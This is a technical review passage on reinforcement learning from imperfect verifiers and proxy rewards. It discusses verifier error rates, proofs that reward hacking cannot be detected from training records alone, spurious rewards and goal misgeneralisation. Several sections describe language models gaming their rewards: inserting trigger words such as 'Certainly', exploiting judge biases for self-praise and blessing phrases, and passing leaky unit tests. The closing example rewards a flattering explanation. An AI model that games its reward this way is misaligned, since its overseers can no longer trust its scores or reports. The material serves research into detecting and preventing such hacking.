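The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and 0.50 for the judge. J differs from accuracy. If 90% of responses are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 0.

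The analysis assumes that a response's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it is correct. The average reward for a response is then the false-positive rate, which is constant, plus J · V. Individual rewards also contain noise that no policy can influence.

Let w be the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly. The verifier accepts a share q of all responses, where

q = (1 − w) · true-positive rate + w · false-positive rate

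The reward has standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO normalises the rewards in a large group, the average advantage is J/σ higher for correct responses than for wrong ones.

To turn this gap into a change in w, write w as 1/(1 + e^−z) and let training adjust z. A wrong response pushes z by its advantage times (1 − w), and a correct one pushes z by its advantage times −w. Wrong responses occur with probability w and correct ones with probability 1 − w, so the average push is −w(1 − w) · J/σ. A small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. With a learning rate of η, this gives

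rate of change of w = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

Everything on the right except J is positive when w is strictly between 0 and 1, so the share of wrong answers shrinks if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and grows if J is negative. A model that never gets the problem right (w = 1) has no correct response to reinforce, so it learns nothing.

Suppose 60% of responses are wrong, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones. Then J is 0.6, the verifier accepts 54% of all responses, and σ is about 0.50. Correct responses get an average advantage of 0.72 and wrong ones −0.48, so w falls at a rate of 0.069η, compared with 0.118η for a perfect verifier. If the verifier instead accepted 30% of correct responses and 90% of wrong ones, J would be −0.6 and w would rise.

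Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not the eventual outcome. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5, though their formula implies that the slowdown grows later in training. If the verifier misjudges 25% of responses in each class, reducing w from 90% to 50% takes about 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it from 10% to 1% takes nearly six times as many. A perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary once almost every response is correct, so dividing by σ amplifies the few remaining differences. A noisy verifier's rewards keep varying, so dividing by σ provides no such boost.

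With a KL penalty, random errors can also change the final result of training, because a smaller J makes the reward and the penalty balance at a higher share of wrong answers.

### Testing the prediction

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit-test verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

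| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of J in every row. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

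The two runs with J = 0.3 ended at different accuracies, and σ may explain why. When 87% of programs are wrong, a verifier that rejects most correct programs accepts only about 4% of all programs, so σ is 0.19. One that accepts most wrong programs accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44. By the formula, learning should start more than twice as fast with the stricter verifier. In the experiment's groups of eight, many of which would contain no program the stricter verifier accepts, it should start only about 25% faster. Rad and colleagues instead cite their late-stage rates, which favour the verifier that did worse.

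Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report a result that seems to contradict the theory. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and scored it by the average share of unit tests that its programs passed. The untrained model scored 0.487. In an exploratory sweep, its best score after training was 0.892 with 5% errors of each kind and 0.781 with 50% errors of each kind. J is zero at 50%, so the theory predicts no improvement there.

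The likely reason is that part of the reward was still accurate. A response without a code block received a penalty of −0.25, and the experiment never corrupted that penalty. The untrained model often used up its token limit before finishing an answer. It could therefore raise its score by learning to finish and present its code, even with no information about whether the code worked. (Some models also improve when the whole reward is random, which is a separate effect.)

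The 0.781 is also the best score from a single random seed. In the main experiment, four runs with 50% errors had an average best score of 0.599 and averaged 0.355 near the end of training, with very large differences between runs. Part of the gap may be due to how the two experiments produced errors. The main one reversed the test results of all 16 responses to a prompt. The exploratory one gave every tested response the same reward in half the groups, so only the format penalty, which was accurate, distinguished responses in those groups. Neither result is a clean test of J = 0.

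Reversing a whole group's results reverses every advantage in it, so at an error rate of e the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the correct one, and it still has the correct sign when e is below one half. The results fit this theory better at the lower error rates. Late in training, the average score was 0.890 with no errors, 0.884 with 20%, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The model may tolerate errors less well than these averages suggest, because the 95% interval at 20% errors allows a loss of 2.9 points.

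J also doesn't fully determine the results when errors are random. With 10% errors, J is 0.8 whether the errors affect whole groups or individual responses, but the best scores averaged 0.891 with group errors and 0.864 with individual errors. Individual errors change which responses in a group look better than others, and normalisation then uses the altered ranking as if it were correct. Results also depend on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions' rewards flipped, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

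### Tests that miss the same bugs every time

Random checker errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but a gap in a test suite doesn't, because the tests accept the same faulty program every time the model writes it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this effect in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python problems for 400 steps, with five runs for each of two rewards. One reward used about three original tests per problem, and the other used about 105 extra tests per problem. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones counted as a false pass.

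During training on the original tests, false passes made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as growth. Their share was also flat in a second small model and fell in a third. The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the extra tests, but this inflation had little effect on ability. On new problems scored with the extra tests, models trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind those trained on the extra tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

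Some false passes aren't real bugs, because some of the extra tests are faulty too. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes from the first model and confirmed 47.6% as wrong programs, with an interval of 36% to 60%. The others included correct programs that a faulty test rejected and programs that failed only on invalid inputs. So close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs.

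Training could reward bugs without making them more common because a false pass receives the same reward as a correct program. When a group contains both, GRPO gives them the same advantage. It reinforces false passes alone only when every accepted program in the group is a false pass, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any accepted program. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have preserved old errors rather than taught new ones.

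Exploiting a gap in one problem's tests also doesn't help with another problem, so the model may have had no general habit to learn. But the optimisation pressure was low. Training raised the first model's accuracy on new problems from the same collection by less than three points. Zhang found no growth in a run twice as long either, but a larger model under more pressure might still find ways to exploit the tests.

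### Errors that a model can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced verifier errors that rewarded a general habit. Their models added and subtracted decimal numbers, so a perfect verifier was available. The researchers changed its verdicts in controlled ways.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format and then received accurate rewards. Consistently accepting certain kinds of wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50, so learning stalled.

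In other runs, the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and continued with mostly correct arithmetic, but it soon earned full reward whether or not the answer was right. With "python", including the word led the model to write code and invent the output, which interfered with the task.

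Damage depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start, multiplied by how much higher responses scored with the trigger than without it. The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. In another comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer caused only a plateau, while an asymmetric version caused a collapse even though it made fewer errors.

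### When hacking feeds itself

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when hacks, which are wrong responses that the verifier accepts, make up a growing share of accepted responses. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response, and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate.

Every response is then correct (G), a hack (H) or rejected (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely fastest. If q is now the hacked share of accepted responses, it grows exactly when

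(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The ratio of hacks to correct responses rises when the parameters move in the direction s_H − s_G. Training raises acceptance by moving them in a direction proportional to (s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G). Training therefore increases the ratio when the dot product of these two directions is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses, but it can also be negative. The second term, hack bias, comes from the hacks' contribution to the reward. It is never negative, and it increases with q if the gradients stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself.

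In the simplest case, the model has three responses, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacked share grows if hacks make up more than half of accepted responses. In a neural network, changing one response also changes others, so the threshold can be much lower. In one of the paper's simulations, hacks started at 30% of accepted responses and their share grew. Correctness rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. When hacks started at 10%, correctness and reward rose together.

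### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't notice this from training records alone, even if those records include every prompt, response, verdict, gradient and parameter.

The proof compares a case where every response the verifier accepts is correct with a case where the same verifier accepts some wrong responses. Training uses only the verdicts, not V, so both cases produce the same records with the same probabilities. Any monitor that sees only the record must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The record can't establish whether the reward was V or a flawed proxy.

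A similar argument rules out a guaranteed remedy. Suppose an adjustment based on the record makes some accepted responses less likely and others more likely. It helps if the hacks are among the responses it makes less likely and does harm if they are among those it makes more likely, but the record is identical in both cases. This limit also applies to penalties for moving away from the starting policy.

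In the proof, any accepted response may be right or wrong. Someone who can do the arithmetic can rule out most of those possibilities by reading the responses, but only by using knowledge of V that is not in the record.

Moya and colleagues get this knowledge from audits, which show whether particular accepted responses are correct. They compute an adjustment that makes the audited hacks less likely, remove any part of it that would change how fast acceptance rises at that moment, and apply the rest. Since every accepted response is either correct or a hack, any probability the adjustment takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

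They tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses.

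After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were.

The second figure is more useful in practice. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, auditing everything it accepts reveals V for every response, and developers could train on V. But the experiment used a single planted hack and error-free audits. Auditing a quarter of the responses might reveal much less about rare or varied hacks, and real auditors make mistakes.

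### Biases that models find and biases they miss

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a language model judge that scores open-ended answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. The judge's ordinary score stood in for V. Responses received an extra 0.5 if they had a chosen feature, which was particular words, a particular format, a blessing phrase or praise for the response itself. The total reward was therefore a sum of two rewards.

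They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. The odds ratio in the table compares successful and unsuccessful responses from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common among the successful ones.

| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
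| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | Not given | Never |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Format | Not given | Never |

Within each dataset, the model found a bias sooner when the feature more often accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that in such cases training on the real task makes the feature more common, which gives the model more chances to discover the bonus. Six cases of hacking are too few to establish a general rule.

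The model never discovered the bonus for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the one for the chosen format on HealthBench. It probably missed the first because it almost never wrote a blessing phrase while following ordinary instructions, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model produces. The model was able to write these phrases, and did so 98.7% of the time when asked. On health questions, it exploited the bonus for blessing phrases before any other. A run in which the model exploits no bias therefore doesn't show that the judge is unbiased, and the model might have discovered both biases with longer training.

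Difficulty did affect how fast a bias spread after its discovery. One bias required a format that the model produced only 66% of the time when asked directly. On VerInstruct, the share of high-scoring responses with that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, even when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. The other biases spread much faster.

Exploiting a bias also lowered performance on the task. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the ordinary judge raised the score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

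Wang and colleagues also built a language model agent to find when hacking began from the training logs. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. This is compatible with the impossibility proof because the agent had its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like. The agent would have more trouble detecting a bias it shared with the judge.

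### Why the same accuracy can lead to different results

Suppose a model makes a real attempt at a problem 90% of the time and succeeds in 60% of those attempts. The other 10% of its responses contain a trigger phrase and are always wrong. One verifier accepts all correct responses and a random 22% of wrong ones. Another accepts all correct responses and every response with the trigger, but no other wrong ones. At the start, both verifiers judge about 90% of responses correctly and have a J of 0.78.

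| Response | Average V | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempt | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Trigger phrase | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |

If the verifier's errors are random, a real attempt still gets a higher reward than a wrong response, so training favours it. But if a trigger phrase makes the verifier accept wrong responses, a wrong response containing the phrase gets the higher reward, and training that maximises the reward makes the phrase more common. Once every response contains it, the verifier accepts everything, its J is zero and all its verdicts are wrong.

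The sign of J still gives the direction of learning at each moment if J describes the model's current responses. But J stays fixed only when errors are random. Training lowers J if the model learns to trigger false acceptances, and raises it if the model learns to avoid false rejections, as Egashira and colleagues' models did when they changed format. Developers can't tell which will happen from an error rate measured on the untrained model's responses, so they need to keep checking the verifier against independent evidence of V as the responses change.

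## Can a proxy train better than the true reward?

An optimiser that finds the best available option can't get more V by maximising something else. But training starts from a particular model and runs for a limited number of steps, so V can be the right goal and still be hard to learn from. In GRPO, for example, the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that all eight responses failed in 18.34% of groups when a model learned to rewrite questions for a search system.

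*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the chance that a group of N contains both successes and failures. If each response succeeds with probability p, it is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures 99% of the time at p = 0.5 but less than 8% of the time at p = 0.01. A pass/fail reward therefore rarely distinguishes between attempts when success is rare. A proxy that gives credit for partial progress could help, provided it doesn't replace the true objective.

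### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that is always safe to add. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to

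[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. An episode of T steps leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever episodes end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

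If P is a bonus of this kind, the mixture λV + (1 − λ)P has the same best policy as V for every λ above zero, but at λ = 0 all policies score equally.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, contrasts this with a bonus that can be collected forever without reaching the goal. A bicycle moves along a short road, losing 1 point per move, and earns 100 for the final move into the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. Moving forward then gains 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain 1 point per round trip indefinitely. A potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal also adds 3 points for moving forward, but it subtracts 3 for moving back. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

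This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, described in a passage Klassen quotes. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for approaching a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Ng and colleagues trace such failures to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also prove that the only changes safe in every environment are potential-based bonuses and multiplying the original reward by a positive number.

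The ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. An agent could then pick the best action from the immediate reward alone. A designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate can be enough. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, one estimate is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store an estimate of each action's long-run reward, the shaping bonus produces the same updates as using the potential to set the initial estimates. The proxy therefore acts as a first guess that the learner can correct with experience.

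Potential-based shaping needs a method that assigns credit step by step, and it has no effect on one that scores only complete responses. In GRPO, for example, all the responses in a group start from the same prompt, so each response's bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean removes this total. A group in which every response fails therefore still provides no learning signal.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

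A reward can also be hard to learn from even when no response scores exactly zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, or how much the score varies across the responses a model is likely to give. If the likely responses all score about the same, the objective is nearly flat around the current model and policy-gradient updates are tiny, even if much better but unlikely responses exist.

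They prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time about tenfold. The bound applies to V as well as to the reward used in training. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, so a small gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

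Accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, doesn't prevent this. A reward model could score three likely responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order, and use the rest of its scale for responses the language model almost never gives. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives a high score to one good response. Their proof assumes that the language model has a separate adjustable number for each response, which a neural network doesn't. Small gaps between scores don't affect best-of-N sampling, because it uses only the ranking to pick the top response.

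To test this, they used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the starting policy. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many comparisons used the starting policy's own responses. They also made a perfectly accurate but low-variance reward by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale.

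| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, no own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a proxy even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward. But with longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

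After one epoch, the rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy on both kinds of response. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed reward. They also ran this comparison with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO's division would enlarge small differences between scores, along with any noise in them, so low variance might do less harm there.

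Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. In a second experiment, which of four public reward models raised the gold score most depended on the language model being trained. High variance speeds up training on a reward whether or not that reward is accurate. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise as much.

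### Random rewards that raised maths scores

A more extreme result seems to show that training can help even when the reward is unrelated to the true objective. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. Between runs, they changed only the rule for awarding 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

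| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Its answer matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| It puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were ones the model often gave, so some were close to correct, and matching them still required a readable final answer. Neither explanation applies to the coin, which accepts correct and wrong responses equally often. J is therefore zero, and the theory of random checker errors predicts no progress.

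The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little with the random and wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data. The other rewards changed the Qwen model's score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in the Qwen model's existing habit of writing Python code. It did so in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Without any training, making the model start with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

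Code doesn't explain all of the gain. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from responses containing Python, the box reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still helped on MATH-500. The low starting score matters too, because some of the gain may be recovery from an unhelpful prompt. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the starting score, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in a list of papers whose reported scores they compare with official or standardised results.

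### Where could the improvement come from?

Shao and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces what the model already tends to do. GRPO clips its updates, which limits how far a token's probability can rise at once. With a 20% limit, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards push equally in both directions on average, so this asymmetry could leave a net push towards tokens that were already likely. When they removed clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, though some runs still improved by chance.

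Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the Qwen model often improved without clipping. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part is random and averages out, while a small correction in a constant direction can add up.

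Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of G responses are correct, the expected loss of useful credit is n(G − n)/G. For groups of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are. Random rewards give correct responses no net credit on average, so this loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given. The formula may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why those scores rise.

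Contamination is another possible explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a newly generated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. As evidence against contamination, Chen and colleagues report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before an unclipped run collapsed. However, they acknowledge signs of contamination in both that model's base and its teacher.

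Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by using synthetic arithmetic. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pre-training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on a more selective mix of data. They trained both versions on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each source of responses.

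| Source of responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the quality of the responses can't be the only cause. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model already had abilities it wasn't using, and that training can bring them out without any information about correctness. In another test, they replaced every question with random tokens. An OLMo version that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% without it.

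The best runs make this look more dependable than it is. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, nearly all of the 72 points gained by the 16 runs in its row combined. The other 15 averaged about 0.4 points. Finding the good run requires testing for correct answers, so choosing which model to keep uses the information about V that was missing from training.

These results don't show that random rewards are better than rewards based on correct answers. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say the gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability. A proxy that raises a Qwen model's score by 20 points may therefore have contributed no more than a random reward would. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families.

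### Keeping a proxy out of training

The contamination dispute also shows that a measure becomes weaker evidence once a model has trained on it. A high MATH-500 score is good evidence of mathematical skill, but much weaker evidence if the model has already seen the problems. The same applies to a proxy used as a reward. OpenAI couldn't use thumbs ratings as an independent check on a model that had trained on them.

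Developers with several proxies therefore have a reason to keep some for evaluation, even if training on them would help. Suppose half of all training runs produce a good model, and a held-back test passes 90% of good models and 30% of bad ones. A model that passes is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If developers train on the test until every model passes, the test no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones, and the chance that a model is good is the share of runs that produce good ones. Training on the test is better only if it raises that share from 50% to more than 75%.

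Training on the test might help if the test measures something that really makes models better. The calculation also assumes that developers can afford to discard the 40% of runs that fail. If they can pay for only one run and will release the result regardless, keeping the test out of training leaves them with a 50% chance of a good model. Any improvement from training on the test is then worth having, though they would have no way to tell whether it had worked.

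A held-back test also loses value if developers keep adjusting their methods until a model passes. The developers are then searching for a high score on the test, even though no gradient comes from it, and they may find a method that produces bad models that pass.

### A good training signal and a good final objective

The best reward can change during training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) starts with programming problems for which none of a model's programs passes every test. A reward given only for passing every test (the full-pass reward) would always be zero, so training first rewards the model for the share of tests passed. Fewer than 1% of its programs pass every test during this phase, but that is enough for the model to start learning from the full-pass reward. Training then switches to that reward, and the model learns to solve the problems reliably. Progress soon stalls if the share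 of tests passed is the only reward.

Partial credit doesn't always make such a difference. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that it sped up early learning without raising the performance ceiling. Models trained with and without partial credit solved nearly the same training problems, and the one trained with it did slightly better with a single attempt but worse with many. Partial credit may matter most when the model almost never fully succeeds at the start of training.

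A training signal has to distinguish between the responses a model gives now, while a final objective has to rank the best responses correctly, including ones the model can't yet produce. Suppose one approach always passes nine tests out of ten, while another passes all ten half the time and none otherwise. The first scores higher on the share of tests passed, by 0.9 to 0.5, although it never produces a working program. The second scores higher on the full-pass reward, but training can only reinforce it once the model has found it. Training can therefore start with the share of tests and switch to the full-pass reward partway through, which raises λ from 0 to 1. If the switch comes too early, every group still scores zero, and if it comes too late, the model may have settled on programs that fail the tenth test.

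## Does a model trained on a mixture come to want that mixture?

Training on λV + (1 − λ)P changes a model according to its responses and their scores. A model's motives, meaning whatever its own decision-making aims at, affect training only if they change its responses, so two models with different motives earn the same reward as long as they behave alike. If training on an equal mixture makes a model choose option C every time, the model might value V and P equally, want a high reward, or have learned to pick the third option on the list. Only a new situation can distinguish these possibilities. The training record contains none, and it isn't even enough to determine whether the reward was V or a flawed proxy.

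### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 and everything else earned 0, so the reward was exactly the intended one. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

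Let V be 10 for getting the coin and P be 10 for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a successful run earned 10 whatever the value of λ. Training at λ = 1 would have been identical to training at λ = 0, and the reward could not favour one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that running right was easier to learn.

Success rates can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But an agent that moved rightward at random got it in 55.50%, because an agent heading right often hits the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

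When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go to it in tests. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55% of the time, ignoring it in those levels loses only about 0.9% of the available reward. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. But no fixed amount of variety in training is enough for every task. When the cheese in a maze was always in the top right corner during training, agents learned to head for the corner, and widening the region where the cheese could appear did not change this until the region was quite large.

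One reward can also produce different goals in different parts of the same agent. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a coin. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to favour the wall at the end of the level. In one test, the agent could walk through that wall. It did so and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before it. Across 950 images, coins made no significant difference to the critic's estimates.

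Agents can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to reward. In another game, keys opened chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys collected every key when there were twice as many keys as chests, even though half the keys were useless.

These goals are descriptions that fit behaviour. Langosco and colleagues count a path as goal-directed if it is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a device that isn't optimising anything. Under this test, an agent in a small grid that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. Several goals can fit the same path, so the permeable wall was needed to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall".

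### Three kinds of motive that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a general way to predict motives. It treats a model's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens a pattern if the actions it leads to earn high reward. A motive is a pattern that favours actions the model expects to bring about some result. It gains influence if pursuing that result causes training to strengthen the pattern.

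Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Suppose a task has ten tests, one of them faulty, and the reward model gives up to 10 points:

| Program | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a plain explanation | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct, with a flattering explanation | 9 | 8 | 17 |
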